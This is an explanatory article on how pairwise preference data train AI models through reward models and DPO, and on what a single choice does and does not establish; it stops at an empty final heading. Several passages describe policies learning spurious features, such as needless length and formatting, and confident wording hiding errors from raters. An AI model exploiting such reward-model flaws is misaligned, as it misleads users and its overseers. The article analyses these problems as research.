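# What a pairwise preference judgment endorses, and how training extends it beyond what was judged

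## What is a preference pair, and how is it used in training?

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers of AI assistants collect from tens of thousands to about a million such pairs for a single model and use them to train it to favour responses like the chosen ones. The best-known form of this technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT in 2022. The technique is useful because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a comparison records only which response was preferred, without the reason.

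### An invented example

Later sections return to this invented example. A user says they are ashamed of their credit-card debt and that the card charges 22% interest. They ask whether to repay the debt or invest the money instead. Response A advises repaying. Its arithmetic is correct, it uses bullet points and a warm tone, it tells the user that many people end up in this position, and it ends by offering to draw up a budget. Response B recommends investing, in two terse sentences with no calculations. Neither response asks whether 22% is the card's actual rate. The rater, the person who compares the two, picks A.

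The pick could rest on any of these, alone or together:

- The advice, which is to clear expensive debt before investing.
- The arithmetic. On a balance of $5,000, interest at 22% costs about $1,100 a year, more than most investors could hope to earn on the same sum.
- The format, since bullet points are quick to scan.
- The tone, which is warm where B is curt.
- The attention to the user's shame. This differs from tone, because a cheerful response could be warm and pass over the shame altogether.
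- The offer of a budget. It also steers the conversation, since the user's next message will probably take it up or turn it down.

A rater who cared only about the advice would give the same label as one who cared only about the bullet points.

### What raters see and what instructions they get

A rater usually sees the conversation so far with the two responses below it. The instructions vary widely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the process for an early Anthropic assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked one of two replies to continue the conversation. The researchers asked them to choose the more helpful and honest reply and otherwise left them to their own intuitions. The researchers did not expect the workers to check facts much, and the workers often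 preferred replies containing web links that did not work.

OpenAI's instructions from the same year, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), were fuller and explained what helpful, truthful and harmless meant. Contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and each ranking yielded up to 36 pairs. They put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A more helpful but less truthful response could therefore be ranked higher during labelling and lower in the evaluations.

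*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, is a good public source for the wording of a complete set of rules for raters. It describes a dataset of some 40,000 pairs from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five raters judged each pair. Each rater picked one of seven options (three strengths of preference in either direction, plus "Neither response is valid") and added a justification of 10 to 50 words. In longer conversations, they judged "only the final assistant turn", taking the earlier turns into account.

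Wang and colleagues also ranked the considerations, with overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Where a question rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, "the response that addresses such mistake or uncertainty should generally be preferred". Under clarity, raters should favour answers that are "more readable due to their formatting". Length and complexity of language count only when two responses tie on everything else, in which case raters "should slightly prefer the shorter one".

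Several of the possible reasons for picking A would be legitimate under these rules. Sound advice and correct sums count towards correctness, and bullet points count towards clarity. Warmth and attention to shame have no separate heading, but the helpfulness rating covers any relevant quality that the other headings miss. The rule about false premises would not distinguish A from B, since both use the 22% figure unverified.

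In practice, raters would not have rated the debt question. Wang and colleagues had them flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, such as "Which stock should I invest in?" A model whose only preference training came from this dataset would still answer questions about debt, but any effect of that training on those answers would come from choices on other subjects.

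Much of what raters record is left out of training. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and averaged them into one label, discarding the pair if even those three diverged widely. They used the written justifications for analysis, not training. About half of the justifications contain words about correctness, about half contain words about clarity or format, and nearly a third contain words about length.

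*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which covers the preceding dataset in the series, used a language model to sort the raters' justifications. Only 5.9% of them cited stylistic factors beyond the headings that raters already scored. The paper attributes this to its guidance that raters focus on substance. That reading is a little generous, because raters told to focus on substance will tend to write about substance whether or not style swayed them.

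Training often discards the strength of a preference too. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, and Lambert describes reducing preferences to chosen and rejected as the most common practice.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on choices, developers need a link between a choice and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

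P(A chosen) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the context, which is everything the model receives before it responds: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns and the latest user message. σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%.

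The scores come from a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which takes the network's internal state at the end of the response and returns one number for the whole text. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

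For the debt pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when A leads by two points, and 2.13 when B leads by two. The loss is steepest when the network scores a pair in the wrong order, so those pairs change the network most. Some developers have tried to make the loss account for the strength of preference. According to Lambert, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference for its Llama 2 model, so that a strong preference required a bigger lead, and dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

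The probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Zhao proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score therefore has no natural zero above which a response is good.

The loss also doesn't depend on why the rater preferred A. Any difference between A's text and B's can be used to raise A's score, and a two-point lead from the bullet points reduces the loss as much as a two-point lead from the advice. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists some of what ends up in this single number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

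### Three routes from choices to a trained model

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a given context.

The classic method is to train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning. The policy π writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses y that the policy writes to prompts x, where π₀ is the starting model. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could end up producing odd texts that the reward model overrates.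 The reward model gives each response a single score, with no breakdown by sentence or feature. In the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, each policy went through 256,000 rounds of writing and scoring, on about 31,000 prompts, and no rater judged the responses during this training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO, 2023) does not use a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces r with an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. Minimising the loss changes the policy directly, raising the odds of A over B relative to the starting model's odds. Basic DPO does not generate new responses during training, so the choice of A affects other conversations only because the same network weights produce the responses there.

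In the third route, an AI model reads the prompt and both responses and picks one, following written directions much as a human rater would. In a widely used set of directions that Lambert reprints, the judge is told to weigh accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things, and to disregard length. In constitutional methods, the directions come from a constitution, a written set of principles for the model's behaviour. The resulting pairs can be used to train a reward model or to run DPO. Developers of the latest models have not made public how they divide the work between human and AI judges.

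By 2026, preference training had become one part of a longer process. Lambert describes recipes that combine it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some that train several specialist models and merge their skills into one.

### Label scope and overextension

All these methods deliberately extend a choice to text that nobody compared, since a model that had learned only to prefer A to B in one conversation about one credit card would be useless. The difficulty is telling which extensions the choice supports.

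The label scope of a choice is the part or aspect of a response that the choice was about. Overextension is training that rewards or penalises something outside the label scope. Suppose the rater picked A purely for its advice. If training then leads the model to recommend repayment to someone with a 25% store card, it stays within the label scope, even though no rater saw that question. Training overextends the choice if it leads the model to use more bullet points or to end more messages with an offer of further help. It also overextends the choice if it makes terse answers rarer, because this rater had no objection to B's brevity. If the rater had picked A for its bullet points instead, the advice would be outside the label scope.

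Overextension is not always harmful. Many users may like bullet points, and the term means only that this particular choice doesn't justify them. Zhao describes a harmful case. Raters often prefer detailed answers to terse ones because the terse ones omit important qualifications. A reward model learns to predict their choices from length, and the policy then learns to write needlessly long answers that score well but serve the user worse.

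The definition is harder to apply to real data, because label scope is a fact about the rater that the label does not record. In another of Zhao's examples, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or concision, or how they would compare two longer answers. The rater may have gone by a general impression and not know either. Outsiders cannot infer it from the finished model, since they rarely have both the raters' instructions and the data. Lambert calls the link from preference data to model behaviour largely unaudited.

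## What does one choice between two responses establish?

A choice between two responses establishes that one rater, on one occasion, ranked one above the other as a reply to a particular context. In the debt example, the rater ranked A above B. Apart from the rater's motives, that ranking leaves much else open, starting with whether A is a good reply.

### The better of two bad responses

A rater who has to choose between two poor responses will pick the better one, and the label will look the same as if both responses had been excellent. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting raters reject every response. NVIDIA's raters already had this option, but for HelpSteer2-Preference the researchers removed the rejected pairs before training.

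Rho and Lee treat rejection as a third choice with a score fixed at zero. The probability of choosing A then becomes:

P(A chosen) = e^R(A) / (1 + e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The 1 in the denominator represents rejecting both responses, which has a score of 0 (e^0 = 1). If A scores 3 and B scores 1, raters pick A 84% of the time and reject both 4% of the time. If A scores −1 and B scores −3, they pick A 26% of the time and reject both 71% of the time. In both cases, when raters pick a response, they pick A 88% of the time, and ordinary pairwise data contain only that 88%.

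The lack of a zero point matters when a system uses scores to decide what to show a user. In best-of-N sampling, for example, the system writes N responses and returns the highest-scoring one, even if it is poor. Rho and Lee found that the number of unacceptable responses returned this way more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Withholding responses that scored below a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70%. The line between acceptable and unacceptable still depends on the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a creative piece that they would not tolerate in a factual answer.

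### Features that both responses share

Neither A nor B includes a question about whether 22% is the card's actual rate. Suppose the rater thinks this omission should lower a response's score by three points. Both scores fall by three and the difference between them stays the same, so A's chance of beating B is the same as if the rater did not mind the omission.

A third response, C, matches A but also asks about the rate. A rater who minds that A doesn't ask would pick C over A 95% of the time, while a rater who is indifferent would pick each half the time. The original choice of A over B is consistent with either rater, so it gives no grounds for treating the unchecked figure as approved or disapproved.

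The arbitrary constant in the scores differs from a shared flaw because it is added to every response to a prompt, so it doesn't change C's lead over A. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, note that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Scores for different prompts therefore can't be compared. If a debt answer scores 5 and a poem scores 2, the debt answer isn't necessarily better. Zhao recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effect on behaviour, and not treating its raw score as an absolute measure.

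A single choice does not establish the size of A's lead either. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size from how often raters disagree, so an 88% win rate means a two-point lead. One pick of A is compatible with any lead, and even with a small deficit, since a response one point behind still wins 27% of the time. Even perfectly consistent raters would not reveal the size, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves error-free rankings unchanged, according to a theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

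The prompt also limits how widely a choice applies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that a prompt usually changes which qualities count, rather than just adding a constant to every response's score. Their example is that people want summaries to be more concise than creative writing. A rater who picks the shorter of two summaries has therefore expressed no view about how long a story should be.

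### A worked example of confounded features

Features are confounded if they always occur together in the data, so we can't tell from the choices which one mattered. A small calculation shows what training does in that case.

Suppose we describe each response with two numbers, its correctness (1 or 0) and its number of bullet points. In every training pair, the chosen response is correct and has three bullet points, while the rejected response is wrong and has none, so the difference (chosen minus rejected) is always (1, 3). The score is a weighted sum, w₁ × correct + w₂ × bullets, and both weights start at zero.

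Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reduces the loss in small steps. With the Bradley-Terry loss, each step adds this to the weights:

η × (1 − p) × (1, 3)

Here η is the step size and p is the probability the model currently gives to the rater's choice. The steps shrink as the model improves but always point in the same direction, so the weights always equal c × (1, 3) for some number c.

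Suppose training stops at c = 0.3, which makes the weights 0.3 and 0.9. The chosen response scores 0.3 + 2.7 = 3 and the rejected one scores 0, so the model gives the raters' choices a probability of σ(3) = 0.95. Now consider a pair that was not in the data: a wrong answer with three bullet points, (0, 3), and a correct answer with none, (1, 0). They score 2.7 and 0.3. The model predicts that the wrong answer will win with probability σ(2.4) = 0.92, although no rater preferred a wrong answer to a correct one.

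Other weights fit the training data equally well. Any weights for which w₁ + 3w₂ = 3 give the same 0.95:

| Weight on correctness | Weight per bullet point | Probability of the raters' choices | Probability that the wrong, bulleted answer beats the correct, plain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Training from zero leads to the first row because of the units in which the features are measured. Within each pair, the number of bullet points differs by three and correctness by one, so bullet points get three times the weight and account for nine-tenths of the lead. If the second number had recorded only whether a response has bullet points, every pair would have differed by (1, 1), the two weights would have been equal, and the new pair would have been a tie. In a real reward model, the features are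 patterns of activity inside a network, and no rater chose their scales.

Even a million more pairs of the same kind would not show how to divide the lead between correctness and bullet points, because each would push the weights along the same line. Pairs with a different mix of features, such as a correct and a wrong answer with equal numbers of bullet points, can separate the two weights. If raters pick the correct answer in 88% of those pairs, w₁ must be 2. Keeping the three-point lead in the original pairs then requires w₂ to be 1/3, so the correct, plain answer would beat the wrong, bulleted one 73% of the time. The same arithmetic applies when the confounded features are values, such as honesty and warmth.

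### What comparison data encode

The calculation took for granted that scores can describe raters' choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that assumption and start from the data. The preference information in a dataset, on their account, is a win rate for each pair of responses in each context. They call the full set of win rates the conditional preference distribution:

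ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

P(x, y, y′) is the probability of finding y as the chosen response and y′ as the rejected response to context x. If 100 raters compare A with B and 88 pick A, A's win rate against B is 0.88, but a pair that nobody compared has no win rate.

Scores can reproduce these win rates only if the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues write this condition as a factorisation, P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′) for some positive function h. The score is then the logarithm of h.

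The condition always holds when, for each prompt, the developer draws the chosen response from a "good" source and the rejected response independently from a "bad" source, for example by pairing a strong model's outputs with a weak model's. The resulting score is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and the bad source would write the response. Anything that distinguishes the strong model's writing from the weak model's then raises the score, including turns of phrase that nobody judged.

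Pairs made by editing a rejected response into a better one break this independence, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may not suit them. But independence is sufficient for a good fit, not necessary, so the model can still fit such pairs. If each response appears in only one pair, scores can match any win rates short of 0% and 100%, because no chain of comparisons links the scores in one pair to those in another. This is reassuring because closely matched pairs are the ones that can separate confounded features.

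When no scores fit the real win rates exactly, training finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest. Pukdee and colleagues prove that "closest" means the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The closest predictions can still be far from the real rates. Suppose A beats B in two comparisons out of three, B beats C in two out of three, and C beats A in two out of three, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If raters compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either one with C, the best fit predicts that A will beat C 57% of the time, although raters picked C in two cases out of three.

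Pukdee and colleagues also tested this on artificial data. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted win rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when scores could represent the preferences, and by 6.6 points when they could not. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, so a large part of the extra error came from the model's form and would remain with more data.

### Preferences without reasons

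Even a perfect set of win rates would not record why raters preferred one response to another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) base a philosophical objection on this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Philosophers call an evaluative concept thick if it also describes the thing evaluated, as "honest" and "funny" do, and thin if it only evaluates, as "better" does. Preference is a thin concept because it only puts one option ahead of another. It may stand for a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgment, and these can differ in a single rater. Someone working under NVIDIA's rules might enjoy B's curtness and still mark A as better, because the rules put correctness ahead of style.

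Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, without the reasons behind people's preferences, a model is unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways the people would endorse. For example, the choice of A over B does not show how the rater would judge a kind, attentive response that recommended investing. A rater who picked A for its advice would reject that response, but one who picked A for its attention to the user's shame might accept it.

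Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in treating helpfulness, honesty and other values as features and weighing them in a single score, but they think this falls short because some values may have no common scale. For example, a person may have to choose between political freedom with a risk of poverty and material security without freedom. They concede this matters less in narrow tasks such as maths homework, where people readily trade correctness against length.

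Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question the features themselves. Judging helpfulness requires working out what the user wants and whether the response serves that aim, so nobody can read it directly off a response as they can count bullet points. A neural network may still be able to learn the concept, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models learn approximations of many evaluative concepts from text. But much of the concept's content must come from somewhere other than the choice between two responses.

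They add that raters usually judge how good a response is of its kind, such as how well it follows instructions. In choosing A, the rater judged it the better assistant reply to a question about debt. The rater did not judge whether the reply is good for the user's life as a whole.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote his example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when the basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. Her ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" reverses when a second apple is added, which violates the standard consistency conditions. Her behaviour still makes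 sense to anyone who knows that it is polite to leave the last apple.

In another of Sen's examples, the menu conveys information. A person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the new option changes what the person believes about the host.

Similarly, a rater might prefer a confident AI response to a hesitant one until a third response exposes a mistake in the confident one. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this change, because it makes the odds between two responses depend only on their scores. A pair taken from a longer ranking, as OpenAI's pairs were, may record a preference that the rater would not have had if shown only those two responses. Showing raters only two responses at a time avoids this mismatch, but the resulting data cannot show whether a third response would have changed their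 preference.

Bossert and Suzumura reply that economists can keep the idea of a stable preference if they state the norm explicitly. Their method lists the options that the norm forbids on each menu and requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every permitted one. The guest then has a stable preference for apples and a rule against taking the last one. This is a sound way to reconcile her choices, but the choices alone do not establish the rule. If the norm is unrestricted, the method can fit any choices, because the norm can forbid whatever the person did not choose. An observer therefore needs independent knowledge of the norm, which for raters could come from their instructions.

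### Can many varied choices reveal the reasons?

Expecting this much from a single choice may seem unreasonable, since developers collect hundreds of thousands of them. A rater who repeatedly picks correct, plain answers over wrong, bulleted ones gives good evidence of caring more about correctness than about bullet points. The two-feature calculation supports this, since adding one new kind of pair was enough to determine both weights.

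According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, developers can estimate what drives choices if the features they consider include everything that affects the raters' scores, and if every combination of those features can occur in the data. In their example of a failure, questions about work always receive formal answers, so no number of choices can separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the formality. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, developers can still estimate the effects, but they need far more data.

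A choice also depends on who makes it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who write specialised questions and also like answers full of jargon. A model trained on their choices could learn to link the preference for jargon to specialised questions, when it comes from the experts' own taste. This confusion can arise when raters write their own prompts, and assigning prompts at random removes it.

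Pukdee and colleagues measure a dataset's variety with a quantity they call connectivity. It compares how much two candidate scoring functions disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the responses that matter later, and takes the worst case. Their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity. For weighted sums like the one above, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences. If every training pair differs by (1, 3), connectivity is zero, however many pairs there are. If correctness and bullet points vary independently and on equal scales in the later responses, replacing one training pair in a hundred with a pair that differs only in correctness raises connectivity to about 0.009, and replacing half raises it to about 0.45.

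The measure has some support from real data. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Training on two safety-focused datasets, which had low connectivity to the test pairs, gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. Training on SHP, which had much higher connectivity, gave 78%, even though it produced smaller score gaps. Training on UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave the highest accuracy, 82%. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

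However, the comparisons have to vary in the right features, and someone has to decide which features those are. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that there are infinitely many possible comparisons and that choosing among them already requires a theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher has to ask about cases such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder, which requires knowing roughly what integrity is. "Theory" may be too strong a word, since a researcher can start with a rough guess and revise it as choices come in. But their point still holds when a developer simply samples pairs from a model. If the model never asks users to confirm an interest rate, comparing its responses won't show what raters think of asking, no matter how many are compared.

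Even unlimited comparisons might not reveal a person's reasons for choosing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of human choice identifiable if infinite, exhaustive comparisons would recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. This standard is demanding for predicting behaviour, but it does not require the reasons to match. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who values honesty because it enables trust. Comparisons could distinguish this person from someone who values honesty for its own sake only if they included cases in which honesty does nothing for trust. Two reasons that favour the same option in every possible case would remain indistinguishable, though the difference would hardly matter for training.

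A more serious gap is that comparisons can show what influences raters without showing whether they approve of that influence. Edelman and colleagues observe that putting a career ahead of relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. Similarly, a well-designed set of comparisons could show that an extra hundred words raises a response's chance of winning by ten percentage points, but not whether raters value the extra detail or mistake length for quality. If someone pointed out that they were making this mistake, they might reject its influence on their choices.

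## What do raters' choices depend on?

Researchers can search thousands of pairs for differences that predict raters' choices, even when nobody recorded the raters' reasons. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, without choosing the features in advance. Formatting, directness and willingness to answer predicted choices well. Raters in one dataset often favoured features that raters in another rejected.

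### Extracting features from paired responses

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the paired responses, so the dataset could show whether raters favor it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response raters chose. In the debt example, bullet points are measurable because A has them and B doesn't. Asking whether 22% is the card's actual rate is not measurable, because neither response does it.

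The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild each difference from a list of 32 features, using about four of them for any one pair.
2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what sets the responses apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the two sets of values correlate.
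3. For each remaining feature, the researchers fit P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ). Here z is how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. A large β means that the feature predicts choices even between responses of equal length.

The first two steps need no labels, so developers can check what a dataset can measure before they pay any raters. PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the seven datasets, show why this check is useful. Both told raters to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM took its responses from 21 different models, and the paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with "diverse values" to each prompt, and these differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM's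 raters therefore had fewer chances to choose between values, regardless of which values they held.

### Preferences in seven datasets

The choices come from different settings. LMArena is a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. HH-RLHF contains the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers from 2022. The Reddit data treat the comment with more upvotes as chosen, although no rater compared the two comments side by side. PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. The labels in the Tulu 3 mixture come from AI judges. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, so their results don't show how raters weigh format against correctness on such questions.

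The table shows some of the results. Each effect is a response's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other response, minus its win rate when it has less, at equal length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Effect on win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs in which the feature varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold text) | +19 | 45% |
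| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 | 22% |
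| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |

These effects are easy to overstate. Because the researchers shuffled which response came first, an effect of +19 points means that the response with more Markdown wins about 59.5% of the time and loses about 40.5%. On LMArena, a response that refuses a request still wins about a third of its comparisons.

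In most of the datasets, raters prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour responses that are critical and stress harms, whereas Community Alignment's raters reject them.

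The clearest conflict concerns refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response had usually refused a sexual or otherwise toxic request while the other complied. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the one that complied, and the researchers later reversed up to 1,000 of these labels to test whether this would produce a safer reward model. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, tended to prefer responses that deflected unethical requests. Developers commonly pool datasets like these, and a reward model trained on the pool has to fit both sets of choices with one score.

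A strong effect can also suggest the wrong value. Community Alignment's figure of −34 points for sustainability probably reflects raters rejecting irrelevant answers, not a lack of concern for the environment. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. About three-quarters of the raters also describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, which makes indifference to the environment a less likely explanation. Their choices don't show how they would judge the same material in reply to a question about home insulation.

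The method is poorly suited to detecting this because it extracts features from the responses alone. Movva and colleagues tried adding the prompt, but this did not make the predictions more accurate, perhaps because you can usually tell from a response what the user asked. Even so, an average over all prompts can't show that a feature is unwelcome in one context and essential in another.

### Do these features cause the choices?

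Movva and colleagues warn that the features correlate with raters' choices but may not have caused them. They fit each feature separately and control only for length. If responses with headings also tend to come from stronger models, some of the 19 points is due to better content. The researchers add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it influenced the raters, which is the problem of confounded features again.

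*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) addresses part of this problem with votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site similar to LMArena. It puts formatting, length and vocabulary into a single model to test whether each feature predicts votes beyond what the others predict. Many of the associations overlapped, but bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable predictors. This makes it less likely that bold text merely stands in for length, though neither study altered a response to see whether the vote changed.

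Some of Community Alignment's raters explained their choices in writing, and these explanations provide another check because the method never used them. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

That is good evidence that the features are related to what raters noticed. It is weaker evidence about the raters' reasons, because a feature could match an explanation that pointed the opposite way. If a rater praised a discussion of AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The 33.3% also shows how easily a broad feature fits a short explanation. And the explanations are an imperfect standard, since people often can't say accurately what influenced them.

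The features also leave out a good deal of what predicts raters' choices. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.67, while a reward model given the full text averaged 0.77. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what makes HH-RLHF's choices predictable.

### Confident wording and judgments of truth

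Researchers have to change a feature deliberately to show that it influences raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo did this with confident wording in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023). They gave five language models a hidden instruction to respond either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rate. The results below exclude refusals.

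| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | The researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error rate fell as the researchers' rose. The researchers' figures come from only a few dozen responses per row, so the increase from 12.5% to 24.6% is uncertain, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

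Tone may not account for the whole effect, because the hidden instructions also changed what the models wrote, and cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test with 800 participants. Each participant saw one image with a short scenario, a model's moral verdict on it and the model's reasoning. The researchers planted errors in some of the reasoning. They also varied its tone at random by swapping words, for example "might" or "possibly" for "definitely" or "it is evident that", and kept the rest of the text the same.

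Confident wording reduced participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 50% of readers would report an error in a neutral version, about 38% would report one in the confident version. Some of that reduction may be fewer false alarms, since participants also reported errors in 15.5% of the error-free explanations.

Tone had almost no effect on whether participants agreed with the verdict or said they would trust the system, so confident wording made readers less critical but not more favourable. The kind of error affected detection far more than tone did. Participants caught 69% of contradictions but only 39% of omissions, where the explanation skipped an important premise. Raters may well miss the most serious fault in the debt example, because it is also an omission: both responses leave out a question they should have included.

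Two experiments suggest that how confident an answer appears can affect how people judge it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers that carried a high- or low-confidence indicator. High-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers had the same two averages, respectively, so the indicator affected ratings as much as correctness did. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging 36 statements known to be wrong cut their acceptance from 59% to 34%. When the hedges instead followed the system's own uncertainty estimates, which also flagged 13 correct statements, the changes were not statistically significant.

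These experiments show that confidence can hide errors from a rater, but none asked people to choose between a confident and a hedged version of the same response. The evidence that confidence makes raters more likely to choose a response is mostly correlational. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality ratings, but could not tell whether raters liked assertive responses or perceived good responses as assertive. The same doubt applies to the lower win rates of responses that express uncertainty in HH-RLHF.

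### When is a preference for style legitimate?

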